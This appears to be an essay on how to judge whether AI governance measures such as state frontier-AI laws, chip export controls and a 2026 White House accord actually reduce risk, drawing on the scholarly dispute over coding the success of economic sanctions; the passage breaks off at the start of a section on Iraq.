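# How to tell whether AI governance reduces risk: lessons from the debate over economic sanctions

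## Why a harm that never happened is hard to credit to a policy

Much of AI governance, which includes laws, export controls and commitments by AI developers, aims to prevent rare but very large harms, such as an AI system breaking into the computers that run a power grid or helping somebody make a biological weapon. If a measure against such an event works, the event doesn't happen. But it may also not happen if the measure is useless and the country is lucky, or if the danger was small all along.

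Saying what a measure achieved therefore requires a counterfactual claim about what would have happened without it, or with a different measure in its place. Scholars of economic sanctions have argued over such claims for forty years. One state restricts trade with another, the other state later changes its policy or fails to, and researchers disagree about how much the restriction influenced the outcome. They have learned a fair amount about how such judgements go wrong, often from one another's mistakes.

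### The measures

An AI intervention can be a law, rule, export control or company promise meant to lower the risk from AI. The interventions now in place in the United States differ considerably in legal force.

Several states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. California's Senate Bill 53, which passed in 2025, is the model for the others, including similar laws in New York and Illinois. Companies design and disclose their own risk practices, and public bodies check their claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. GovAI argues for this design by starting from an "evidence dilemma": legislators may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 requires companies to produce evidence now that lawmakers can use later.

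A safety framework is a developer's published account of which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A typical framework names a threshold, such as giving real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will have ready before releasing a model that crosses that threshold. At first, companies wrote these documents voluntarily.

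Chip export controls restrict access to hardware. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences to export advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking machines to China. Under the original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials presume at the start that they will refuse most applications. The department has since revised the controls several times, tightening them in some cases and loosening them in others.

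The newest measure also has the least legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing" and is, in Trump's phrase, "morally binding". The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking into others (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). In December, Trump's AI task force set deadlines for each company to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for its internal controls a month later (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem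 Post).

### From a rule to less harm

A rule prevents harm in four steps. Companies comply, they change their behaviour, the hazard shrinks, and harms become fewer or milder. Under the accord's provision on auditors, a company complies when it hires one. Its behaviour changes if, for example, the auditor finds that a model under test can reach the open internet, and engineers close a connection they would otherwise have left open. The hazard shrinks if the company's models are then less likely to get into other people's systems. Harm falls only if somebody would otherwise have suffered a break-in, and if no other model or attacker does the same damage instead.

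Any step can succeed while the next one fails. A company that already had an outside auditor in August can meet the December deadline without doing anything new. An auditor can insist on a test that misses the dangerous behaviour. A developer can make its own model refuse to write attack software, but an attacker can then use a competitor's.

"Did the rule work?" can mean at least three things. Someone with access to a company's records can usually tell whether it followed the rule. It is harder to tell whether the rule changed what the company did, because that depends on what the company would have done without it. It is harder still to tell whether the rule lowered risk, because that depends on what would have happened to everyone else without the rule.

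Sanctions scholars know that a government can comply with a demand without the sanctions having changed its behaviour. In 1965 the United States put economic pressure on India over its agricultural policy, and India adopted the policy that Washington wanted. The best-known database of sanctions counts the episode as a success. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) counts it as a failure, because India had already decided on that policy.

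A safety rule's compliance rate can be much higher than the share of harm the rule prevents. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of developers comply, and that 40% of those do something they would not otherwise have done. Suppose also that this change cuts the hazard from their models by a quarter, and that developers' models cause half of the harm in question. If developers contribute equally to the hazard, the rule reduces harm by 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 4.5%. That reduction may still be well worth having, but the public would learn very little about it from a minister's announcement of "90% compliance".

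### Ten quiet years

Could one skip the chain and simply watch for catastrophes? For rare events this goes badly, and a short calculation shows how badly.

Suppose that without any policy the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% in each year, and that a policy, if it works, cuts this to 1%. Treat the years as independent. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then

- with a working policy: 0.99^10 ≈ 0.904, or about 90%;
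- with a useless policy: 0.98^10 ≈ 0.817, or about 82%.

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that the policy works. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the policy works divided by its probability if the policy does not. Here the ratio is 0.904 / 0.817, or about 1.11, so a decade without the harm raises the observer's confidence only from 50% to about 53%.

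The observer's confidence grows slowly with more waiting. Under the same assumptions, it would take about 108 quiet years to reach 75% and about 290 to reach 95%. A catastrophe would be more informative than a quiet decade. The chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is about 10% if the policy works and 18% if it does not, so the observer's confidence that the policy had been halving the risk would fall to 34%, although opponents would no doubt call it a proven failure.

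A policy's effect is harder to detect when the harm is rare, even if the policy reduces the risk by the same proportion. For comparison, suppose a policy halves a harm that would otherwise occur about twenty times a year. If the events are independent, a single year with ten of them favours "the policy works" over "the policy does nothing" by more than twenty to one.

The policy may still be worth having, because it lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe in the decade from about 18% to about 10%. For a large enough catastrophe, that reduction would justify a great deal of expense. But even an observer who knew that the policy halves the risk could not tell whether it had kept a particular decade quiet. Out of a hundred decades with the policy, about 90 would be quiet, and about 82 of those would have been quiet without it. The chance that the policy prevented a catastrophe in any given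 quiet decade is therefore a little under 10%, assuming that it never causes one.

The example also makes the problem look easier than it is. It treats the two annual risks as known and constant, but nobody knows either one, and AI systems change from month to month. It also leaves out the sceptic's view that the danger was never large. If we add a third hypothesis, that the annual risk is 0.1% with or without the policy, and give all three equal weight at the start, then after ten years without the harm the small-danger hypothesis has a probability of 37%, the working policy 33% and the useless policy 30%. The quiet years are therefore stronger evidence that the policy was unnecessary than that it worked.

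The rule from the previous section, with its 4.5% reduction in risk, is even harder to credit. It would lower a 2% annual risk to 1.91%, and ten years without the harm would raise an undecided observer's confidence that the rule works from 50% to only 50.2%. Anyone who wants to judge such a rule has to look at the steps between the rule and the harm.

### What sanctions have in common with AI rules

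Sanctions are a useful comparison because their record is contested in the same way. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott built the database that scores India as a success. They credited sanctions with success in 34% of its 115 episodes from 1914 to 1990, while Pape accepted five cases. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about what would have happened without the sanctions. Pape credits a sanction only if the target (the sanctioned state) conceded a significant part of what the sender (the sanctioning state) demanded, if the threat or the sanction came first, and if there is no more credible explanation for the concession. Most of the argument is about the last condition, which applies to AI with little change. A developer that tightens its testing after a new law may be responding to the law, or to a lawsuit, a nervous customer or an embarrassing incident.

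Chip controls have already produced a dispute of this kind. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, holds that the controls' main effect has been to speed up China's adoption of its own equipment and products. FDD (2025), another Washington think tank, replies in effect that China's drive for self-sufficiency predates the controls, which began to take shape only after 2019, and that the controls have left Chinese companies with inferior chips that need more power and space for the same work. The two accounts describe the same industry but disagree about what it would be like if Washington had done nothing, and no data exist on that. In the AI Frontiers article *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, the historian Miller (2025) accordingly begins his assessment of China's chipmaking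 with the counterfactual.

Targets also adapt. Pape observes that modern states can usually soften the damage of sanctions by finding substitutes, and that unpopular rulers can often shift the burden onto their opponents. Chinese AI companies, for example, rented time on American chips in data centres outside China instead of importing the chips. The Commerce Department acted against this in November 2026 with a rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It also lists new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,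 because of the risk that chips sent there end up elsewhere.

While Chinese companies could rent chips abroad, chip shipments to China could have dropped to nothing without an equal drop in the computing power those companies used, so a count of shipments would have overstated the policy's effect. A policy's effect in its first year, before the target has found a way around it, is also a poor guide to its effect in the fifth.

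### Where the comparison strains

"Sanctions" is a loose term, and Pape's paper is useful partly because he uses it precisely, distinguishing strategies of economic pressure by what the sender wants to achieve.

| Strategy | What the sender wants | Pape's main measure of the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions | To make the target government change its political behaviour, by lowering the country's overall economic welfare | Loss of national income over time |
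| Trade war | Better terms of trade for itself | Change in the price the target receives or pays |
| Economic warfare | A weaker military opponent, by way of a weaker economy | Change in military production |
| Strategic embargo | To deny an adversary specific critical goods, and so prevent or delay gains in its military capability | None of its own; Pape treats it as a special case of economic warfare |

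Pape calls a US threat of economic punishment against China a sanction when the dispute is over human rights and a trade war when it is over copyright, even though the tools can be identical. One action can also serve two strategies and succeed at one while failing at the other. By his account, the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War succeeded as economic warfare because it contributed to Germany's military defeat, but failed as a sanction because it never produced popular pressure that made the German government give in.

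Chip controls look most like a strategic embargo. Pape does not count embargoes as economic sanctions, because they do not depend on what the target does and so do not coerce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the 2022 rule was meant to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, intelligence work and surveillance. It did not offer to lift the controls if Beijing changed some policy. The loosening of January 2026 also fits this description. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval for chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 and made no political demand of the Chinese government; its conditions concern supply to American customers, export volume, laboratory testing and the buyer's security.

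The fit is not perfect. On the day it announced the 2022 controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security also set out a policy on foreign governments that obstruct its inspections (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). If a host government keeps blocking checks on how a company uses American goods, the company can end up on a list that restricts its access to American technology. This threat depends on how the government behaves, so it is coercive in a small way.

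If the chip controls are mainly an embargo, the well-known success rates for sanctions are little help in judging them. Washington asked Beijing for no concession, so the lack of one doesn't mean the controls failed. The better test is how much computing power China has, and how soon, compared with what it would have had without them. The closest category to chip controls in the data from Hufbauer and his colleagues is impairing an adversary's military potential. It holds ten cases, of which two, the world wars, were successes.

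David Baldwin, whose book *Economic Statecraft* (1985) set much of the agenda for the field, did not accept Pape's boundaries. He wanted a broad concept that includes economic warfare, signals to third parties and plain punishment, and he held that making a target suffer for defiance is already a partial success. Pape answers that success has different causes for different aims, so grouping the aims together hides those causes, and that a policy which succeeds merely because it hurts somebody can never fail. For AI policy, it seems right to study embargoes alongside sanctions, as Baldwin wanted, but to judge them by a separate standard, as Pape argues. Pape's second objection also applies to domestic safety laws, which could never fail if they counted as successes once companies had spent money on them.

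The comparison with sanctions is even looser for state safety laws and the accord, because they have no foreign target. California can demand documents from the companies it regulates, which gives evaluators an advantage over those studying sanctions, since no sender can make a hostile government publish its plans. The companies may also share some of the rule's aims, which sanctioned governments seldom do. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord and told reporters that it was only "a start". Willing signatories are likely to comply, but their compliance is doubtful evidence that the accord changed their behaviour, because the companies that sign most readily may have had the least to change.

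Sanctions scholars had an easier job in another respect, because they could usually observe an outcome. A sanction comes with a demand, and the target either meets it or does not, though researchers disagree about the cause and sometimes about whether a concession was large enough to count. If a law against AI catastrophe works, the catastrophe does not happen, and there is no event to observe. Sanctions scholars also had 115 episodes to study, while frontier AI has only a handful of laws, most of them too new to have a record.

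## Coded case databases: how one record gave 40 successes or 5

Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott used case coding to judge how 115 sanctions episodes turned out. They wrote a short history of each episode, scored it under written rules and counted the scores. For years nobody had a comparable collection. Nooruddin (2011) describes theirs as the basis of all published statistical work on whether sanctions succeed, and according to the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), both optimists and sceptics cite it. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott counted 40 successes, but Pape accepted only five of them.

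### How the scoring works

The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) sets out the method. An episode qualifies if a government withdraws normal trade or financial relations, or threatens to, to change another state's political behaviour. Because officials often hide their real aims, the coders work out what the sanctioning government wanted by using accounts from journalists and historians as well as its public statements. They then give the episode two scores.

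| Score | Policy result: did the sender get what it wanted? | Sanctions contribution: did the sanctions help? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | They made things worse |
| 2 | Unclear, possibly | Little or not at all |
| 3 | In part | Substantially |
| 4 | Largely or entirely | Decisively |

The coders multiply the two scores and count a product of 9 or more as a success. Since 4 × 2 is only 8, an episode passes only if both scores are at least 3. In Panama, for example, the United States imposed sanctions to get rid of the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, and eventually removed him by force. The policy result is 4, but the sanctions' contribution is 2, so the episode counts as a failure for sanctions even though the United States achieved its goal.

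Hufbauer and colleagues are open about how much judgement this takes. They rely on earlier scholars' conclusions about each episode, and they say the method works better when at least two scholars have studied the episode.

Pape used the 1990 edition. The third edition extends the record to 2000 and splits its 174 case studies into 204 observations because some have several targets, goals or phases.

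| Sender's goal | Successes, 1990 edition | Successes, 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 17 of 51 (33%) | 22 of 43 (51%) |
| Destabilising or changing a government | 11 of 21 (52%) | 25 of 80 (31%) |
| Disrupting a minor military adventure | 6 of 18 (33%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Impairing military potential | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Other major policy change | 5 of 20 (25%) | 10 of 33 (30%) |
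| All | 41 of 120 (34%) | 70 of 204 (34%) |

(The 1990 totals are slightly higher than 40 and 115 because five episodes appear twice, one of them a success.)

The overall success rate is the same in both editions, but the table suggests different advice in each. Sanctions appeared to work best at bringing down governments in the 1990 edition, and at achieving modest goals in the 2007 edition. New episodes explain some of this change, but so does the reclassification of old ones. In 1990, "modest" goals included human rights and nuclear non-proliferation. The 2007 edition moved the disputes over South Korea's and Taiwan's nuclear plans to "military potential", and American pressure on Brazil in 1977 to "regime change", which by then also covered democratisation.

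The wording of the contribution scale also changed. A score of 3 meant a "modest" contribution in 1990. In the third edition, it means a "substantial" contribution in the description of the method but still a "modest" one in the concluding chapter.

That wording matters because 51 of the 70 successes in the third edition's tables have a contribution score of 3, the lowest that can count as a success. If the coders had scored every contribution one step lower, only 19 successes would be left, or 9% of the observations. If they had scored every contribution one step higher, there would be 110, or 54%. The familiar success rate of about a third therefore depends heavily on what the coders took "substantial" to mean.

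### Pape's recount

Most of the work in Pape's recount falls to his third criterion, that nothing else explains the concession more credibly. He wrote rules for applying it when the sender also used force:

- If the sender conquers the target, the conquest is always the better explanation. The target held out until it lost, so the economic pressure had failed to persuade it.
- If a coup or an assassination removes the government, sanctions get credit only if they led to it and the sender did not otherwise encourage or equip the plotters.
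- If the target gives in to a threat, timing decides. A concession that comes long after the sanctions but soon after a military threat is credited to the threat, unless the target's leaders credibly said otherwise at the time.
- If the sanction and the military threat came within days of each other and no such statements survive, the case is indeterminate.

Applied to the 40 successes, the criteria gave the following result.

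| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 | Under pressure from the Arab League, Canada agreed in 1979 not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem |
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Indian troops conquered Hyderabad in 1948 |
| No meaningful concession | 8 | Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel and carried on |
| Trade dispute, not a sanction | 6 | The United States wanted compensation for property that Peru had expropriated |
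| Indeterminate | 3 | South Africa choked Lesotho's economy while sending commandos across the border |

At least one of the five successes is uncertain. Besides Canada, they are the Soviet Union's release of six British prisoners in 1933, South Korea's cancellation of a nuclear reprocessing plant, El Salvador's agreement to keep three murderers in prison, and Nepal's agreement not to buy Chinese weapons. Pape finds the causes of the South Korean decision "quite unclear" and credits sanctions because he lacks firm documents for any other explanation. Under his rule, sanctions are therefore more likely to get credit where records are sparse, and newly released documents could reduce the count to four.

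Five out of 115 is about 4%. Pape also argues that 30 of the 115 entries are duplicates or don't belong in the data, mostly because they are trade disputes, embargoes or wartime blockades. Without them the rate is 5 in 85, or 6%. Counting the three indeterminate cases as successes raises it to 9%.

Pape argues that sanctions had enough time to work before force was used. In the eight cases he calls successful or indeterminate, the target gave in after 14 months on average, while in the 18 cases that force decided, sanctions had lasted an average of 30 months. This is suggestive, but eight cases are few to generalise from.

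A more serious weakness is that he rechecked outcomes only for the 40 claimed successes. If the original coders had wrongly marked some of the other 75 episodes as failures, he would not have found out, so his recount could only go down. (Neither count includes threats that worked in private and left no record.)

### Rhodesia under both rules

In November 1965 the white minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain, which had been planning for majority rule. Britain banned almost all trade with Rhodesia that month, and in 1966 and 1968 the UN Security Council called on other countries to do the same. The white government gave up power in December 1979.

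Hufbauer and colleagues give the episode a policy result of 4, because the senders got what they wanted, and a contribution of 3. The product is 12, which they count as a success.

Pape agrees that the government conceded and that the sanctions came first. He rejects the case on his third criterion, because he thinks the guerrilla war explains the outcome better. His evidence is mostly economic. Rhodesia's output fell by 5% in the first year of sanctions, but then grew by almost 8% a year from 1967 to 1974. From 1965 to 1975 black employment grew by 44.1% and the black population by 43.4%, so unemployment hardly changed. This counts against the suggestion by some writers that sanctions put black Rhodesians out of work and so drove them to join the guerrillas.

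The war, however, escalated. The guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more help from China and the Soviet Union, and their numbers rose from under 100 in the early 1970s to about 50,000 by late 1979. By 1977 the government was calling up white men aged 25 to 33 for 190 days a year, which hurt the economy considerably.

This is good evidence that the war was the main cause, but weaker evidence that the sanctions contributed nothing. An economy that grows by 8% a year under sanctions might have grown faster without them, and the government might then have had more money for its army. Pape's growth figures can't rule this out, because they measure only the growth that occurred.

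Two coders could agree on every fact about Rhodesia and still score it differently. Suppose sanctions brought the settlement forward by two years. A coder using the 1-to-4 scales could reasonably call that a substantial contribution and record a success. A coder using Pape's approach would record a failure, because Pape treats economic pressure that only speeds up a military defeat as economic warfare.

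The date of the coding matters too. Van Bergeijk (2019) recalls in *Can the Sanction Debate Be Resolved?* that the peace researcher Johan Galtung used Rhodesia in 1967 to develop a theory of why sanctions disappoint. A coder working in 1975 would have had to give Rhodesia a 1 for policy result.

### Facts, definitions and credit

Elliott replied for the original team in *The Sanctions Glass* (1998). She argued that Pape had mistaken the purpose of their study, which was to examine whether and how sanctions contributed to the outcomes senders wanted, not whether sanctions caused them. Pape stood by his findings in a rejoinder, *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998).

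Elliott's answer is fair for some of the 35 disputed cases and irrelevant to others. It helps to sort the cases by what the two sides would have to settle.

**Causal credit** is at issue in about 21 cases: the 18 that Pape attributes to force, the two in which he thinks sanctions or force alone would probably have been enough, and the Indian case of 1965. Whether these count as successes depends mostly on whether sanctions need to have caused the outcome or only contributed to it.

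The disagreement over the six trade disputes is about **definitions**. Hufbauer and colleagues also exclude ordinary commercial quarrels, but they keep Cold War expropriations, arguing that these often had political and ideological sides. Pape finds that the senders in the four expropriation cases demanded only compensation. New evidence about the outcomes would not settle this. Including all six cases would raise Pape's total only from five successes to nine, because he finds that the target gave in only four times. Baldwin, who defines success more broadly, would draw the line somewhere else.

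The other eight disagreements are about **facts**, usually about whether the target conceded anything of substance. Elliott's distinction doesn't help with these, because if the target conceded nothing, sanctions cannot have contributed to a concession.

The sorting is rough. Whether a concession is partial or trivial depends on the coder's threshold as well as on what happened, and some arguments about credit include factual disputes. In November 1956, for instance, Britain and France halted their invasion of Egypt. Those who credit American financial pressure rely on the memoirs of Harold Macmillan, then Britain's finance minister, who recalled telling the cabinet that Britain had lost $280 million of its reserves in a week. Pape reports that Treasury records show a loss of $85 million. Records can settle a dispute like that, but not the question of how much help makes a contribution "substantial".

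Which rule is better depends on the question. The contribution score is reasonable for a government that is already using diplomacy and military pressure and wants to know whether sanctions would add anything. Pape's recount is more useful to a government that hopes to avoid a war, because it comes closer to measuring how often sanctions work without force.

People wrongly used a number meant for the first question to answer the second. In December 1990, when Congress was deciding between sanctions and war, Hufbauer and Schott told it that sanctions would probably make Iraq leave Kuwait, though this might take a year or two.

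The original team conceded little on individual cases. In the third edition, three of the 40 successes score below the threshold of 9: Hyderabad, with 8, and France's pressure on Tunisia in 1964 and America's on Brazil in 1977, with 6 each. Pape had rejected all three. The other 37 reach 9 on at least one goal. India in 1965 has the maximum of 16. So does Greece's withdrawal from Bulgaria in 1925, although by Pape's account the League of Nations had considered economic sanctions and decided to send warships instead. The team's definition of sanctions includes threats, so it may have counted the League's discussion as one.

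### What statistics could not repair

Other researchers accepted the scores and tested whether the lessons drawn from them held up. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the data with ordered logit, a statistical method for outcomes that come in ranked grades. Most of the relationships behind the original study's policy recommendations were statistically insignificant, and two held only under certain conditions. For example, cooperation among senders made success less likely only when no international organisation was involved.

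Jaleh Dashti-Gibson, Patricia Davis and Benjamin Radcliff objected in 1997 to multiplying the two scores. They argued that a statistical study is supposed to estimate how much sanctions contribute to an outcome, and it can't do that properly if the outcome score already includes someone's opinion of that contribution. Hufbauer and colleagues quote this objection and partly accept it. They still multiply the scores, because policymakers want to know both whether they will get the result they want and whether sanctions will help, but they also analyze each score separately.

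Their models explained only 15 to 24% of the variation between success and failure, and several factors that the authors believe are important were not statistically significant. The third edition replaced the nine "commandments" for policymakers in earlier editions with seven "recommendations". The authors say they softened the word partly because of these results.

Studies that used better statistics still disagreed. *Distinguishing characteristics of degrees of success and failure in economic sanctions episodes* (1998) reports that success comes most easily when the goal is not modest, the opposite of what the third edition's success rates suggest. Van Bergeijk reviewed 36 studies of whether sanctions work better between countries that trade a lot. The early studies agreed that they do, but since about 2000 some have found a strong effect in one direction and some in the other. After he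 and his colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results, the effect was very small.

By then researchers had three main collections, but van Bergeijk points out that they were built in similar ways and that each is small by statistical standards. He adds that updates often change the coding, so the same episodes can give different results between versions. He does not think this explains the dispute over trade, where the choice of version made no difference. He proposes that researchers stop scoring success by judgement and instead model, country by country, how sanctions affect measurable outcomes such as oil revenue.

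### Scoring the spread of safety frameworks

Both rules can be tried on a case from AI governance. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Most, but not all, of the companies did.

If the governments are the sender and published frameworks are the goal, a coder using the rule of Hufbauer and colleagues could give the policy result a 4, since the governments largely got what they wanted, and the contribution a 3, since they obtained a joint promise with a date attached. The product is 12, which counts as a success. A stricter coder who counted the missing frameworks might give the policy result a 3, and the product of 9 would still count as a success.

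Under Pape's criteria the case looks worse. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, months before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot have prompted them. The companies that published later had other reasons to do so, since their competitors already had frameworks, customers were asking about safety, and legislators were drafting laws. A coder might well find one of these a more credible explanation than an unenforceable promise.

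Even the starting date is open to argument. Britain had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. A coder who uses that request as the starting date would count OpenAI's framework as coming after it.

Much of the disagreement comes from giving sixteen companies a single score. The two rules agree more often if the coders score each company separately.

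| What the coder finds about a company | Product of the two scores | Pape's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| It had a framework before the request | 4 × 2 = 8, failure | Failure |
| It published later, but its papers show that it had already decided to | 4 × 2 = 8, failure | Failure |
| It published later, mainly because customers insisted, and the request helped | 4 × 3 = 12, success | Failure |
| It published later, and the coder finds no other pressure | 4 × 3 = 12 or more, success | Success |
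| It published later, just after a rival did, and no papers explain why | 8 or 12, depending on the coder | Indeterminate |

The rules still classify a company that had several reasons to act differently, as they did Rhodesia. A success in this table means only that the governments obtained a document.

### Coding that others can check

Some of these quarrels were avoidable, and anyone who builds a database of AI interventions could avoid them fairly cheaply.

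Coders should write their rules before they look at the cases, and should define each score by what would have happened without the intervention. Coders can disagree about what "substantial contribution" means. A definition such as "without the request, the company would have published at least a year later, or never" is still hard to judge, but it gives them the same question to answer. The rules should also fix the unit (one company or sixteen), the start date for measuring the effect and the date of the final score.

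At least two people, preferably with no theory to defend, should then score every case from the same file without seeing each other's answers. They should check the apparent failures as carefully as the successes.

They should also publish how often they agreed, and correct the figure for luck. The sanctions data show why. Suppose we treat Pape as a second coder who left the 75 failures alone. The two codings then agree on 80 of the 115 cases, the 75 failures and five successes, which is 70% and sounds respectable. But one coding has so few successes that the two would often agree by accident. If each had handed out its successes at random, they would have agreed on about 64% of cases anyway. A common measure called Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

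(0.696 − 0.639) / (1 − 0.639) ≈ 0.16

Kappa is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If a database had reported a kappa of 0.16 for its success scores, readers would have known not to rely on its success rate. Even high agreement doesn't show that the scores are correct, because coders who share a bad rule will agree on the wrong answer.

Finally, coders need an "indeterminate" category and should report results with those cases counted both ways, as Pape did when he gave 6% and 9%. For AI the range would probably be much wider, because companies seldom publish the discussions in which they decide to adopt a safety measure. Without those records, a coder often can't tell whether a company responded to a government or was going to act anyway.

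## Stated and shifting aims: what a policy is scored against

Two researchers scoring the same policy can agree about everything it caused and still disagree about whether it succeeded, because they have different ideas of its aim. The evidence for that aim is mostly documents with dates on them, such as statutes, speeches, press releases and memoirs. Several aims often appear in these documents, and one stated later can be easier to meet than one stated earlier.

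### Whether a tool works and whether to use it

Governments kept imposing sanctions during decades when most scholars thought them ineffective, and the officials involved often had doubts too. Nossal (1989) observed that people in government who eagerly embrace sanctions are just as prone to dismiss them.

David Baldwin's *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (1999) argues that a sensible official may choose sanctions that will probably fail if the alternatives are worse. Some scholars had concluded that officials who did this were fools, but those scholars were asking whether sanctions work, while the officials had to decide whether to use them.

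Baldwin calls his approach the logic of choice. Choosing means comparing options, each of which has a cost. An official therefore needs to know how effective a tool is likely to be, for which goals and targets, at what cost, and compared with which alternatives. A success rate helps with only the first of these questions, and only in part.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government values a concession at 100 units and has three options.

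| Option | Chance of the concession | Cost | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 20% | 5 | 15 |
| War | 60% | 70 | −10 |
| Business as usual | 2% | 0 | 2 |

Sanctions are the best choice here even though they fail four times out of five, and war is the worst despite being three times as likely to work. Baldwin adds, drawing on the economist Herbert Simon, that a government that chooses sanctions still has the other 65 units. The gap is therefore wider, because war should be compared with sanctions plus whatever else the government can do with those units.

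Baldwin applies the same reasoning to the success rate of about 35% for sanctions, asking what other writers were comparing it with when they called it low. Estimates of how often states win the wars they start range from 40% to 72%, and he distrusts even those because the studies behind them seldom define victory and often ignore what the winner gave up to achieve it.

He is also careful about what "doing nothing" means. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States had already agreed to sell it 25 million tons of grain in the following year. Critics of President Carter's partial grain embargo thought he should have left the shipments alone, but that would have meant going ahead with the largest Russian grain deal on record. A policy should be compared with the future that would follow from not acting, which may be quite different from the situation on the day of the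 decision.

### Five dimensions of success

Baldwin wants scholars to judge a sanction's success on five dimensions. Other things being equal, a sanction is more successful the further it goes in the direction listed here on any of them.

| Dimension | What counts towards success | Baldwin's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | A larger effect, on more issues, among more people or countries | Effects on tariffs, nuclear tests or human rights |
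| Cost to the user | A lower cost, though a signal has to cost something to be believed | The grain embargo carried more weight than a diplomatic protest |
| Cost to the target | A higher price for refusing to comply | Iraq lost oil income for as long as it stayed in Kuwait |
| Stakes for the user | A more important goal | Even a small contribution to winning the Second World War was valuable |
| Stakes for the target | A harder demand | Rhodesia and South Africa had to change how they were governed |

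The last dimension adjusts the score for the difficulty of the task, as judges do in competitive diving. Baldwin concedes that the five dimensions have no common unit for adding them together. A foreign ministry therefore has to make rough judgements, whereas a company can convert everything into money.

For the third dimension, Baldwin counts what a target loses by refusing to comply. Under a domestic AI law such as California's SB 53, that row would include a fine for ignoring the law but not the salaries a company pays to comply with it. Legislators normally want compliance to be cheap.

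### Can such a policy fail?

The third dimension is open to Pape's objection that no sanction can fail if any cost to the target counts as a partial success. Pape added in a further exchange in 1998 that a stubborn target's suffering "does not turn failure into success" (quoted in Baldwin 2000, *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy*).

Baldwin answered with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. An enemy buys a bullet, and you buy a bulletproof vest to protect yourself. The enemy wasted his money if the vest was cheap, but spent it well if the vest was expensive, even though he never hit you.

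The example sets a stricter test than the claim it defends. Schelling's enemy can fail, because success depends on how much the vest cost compared with the bullet. Likewise, some sanctions will fail if they are scored on whether they cost the target more than they cost the sender. Pape is right that giving credit for any cost at all does not test whether a sanction worked.

Pape also defended his narrow question by arguing that it is useful in itself to learn that a tool rarely works. That is true, but he went on to draw a broader conclusion. In his 1997 article, he first sets aside whether sanctions can substitute for war, since answering that would require a study of both. Later, as Baldwin points out, he concludes from a success rate under 5% that sanctions are not yet "a reliable alternative to military force". To support that conclusion, he would also need the success rate of military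 force and the costs of both.

Pape's strict standard should be used first, to score each aim, because a coder needs to be able to record a failure. Baldwin's comparison with the alternatives should then guide the decision about which tool to use, since a tool that scored poorly may still be the best available.

### Real aims and announced ones

Scoring a policy depends on knowing its aim. Baldwin warns that politicians have a reason to understate their aims, because it is easier to declare success on a modest goal. When President Clinton threatened Iraq with air strikes in February 1998, the press noticed that he had stated a goal he could hardly fail to meet. Baldwin argues that scholars should score a policy against what its makers really wanted.

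This advice is sound but hard to apply. Scorers can read an announced aim but have to infer a hidden one, and those who favor or oppose the policy can infer whichever aim gives the verdict they want. A reasonable safeguard is to accept a hidden aim only if somebody with authority over the policy acted on it or recorded it at the time.

Jones and Portela (2020), in *Evaluating the success of international sanctions*, give examples of sanctions whose official aims differed from what policymakers wanted. American officials reportedly wanted regime change in Myanmar, but the 2003 law that imposed the sanctions listed smaller goals, such as strengthening the country's democratic forces. In Iraq, the hidden aim was also larger than the official one.

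### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

In August 1990 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq to make it withdraw from Kuwait. By one estimate, the sanctions cut the Iraqi economy in half. Saddam Hussein kept his troops in Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove them out in early 1991.

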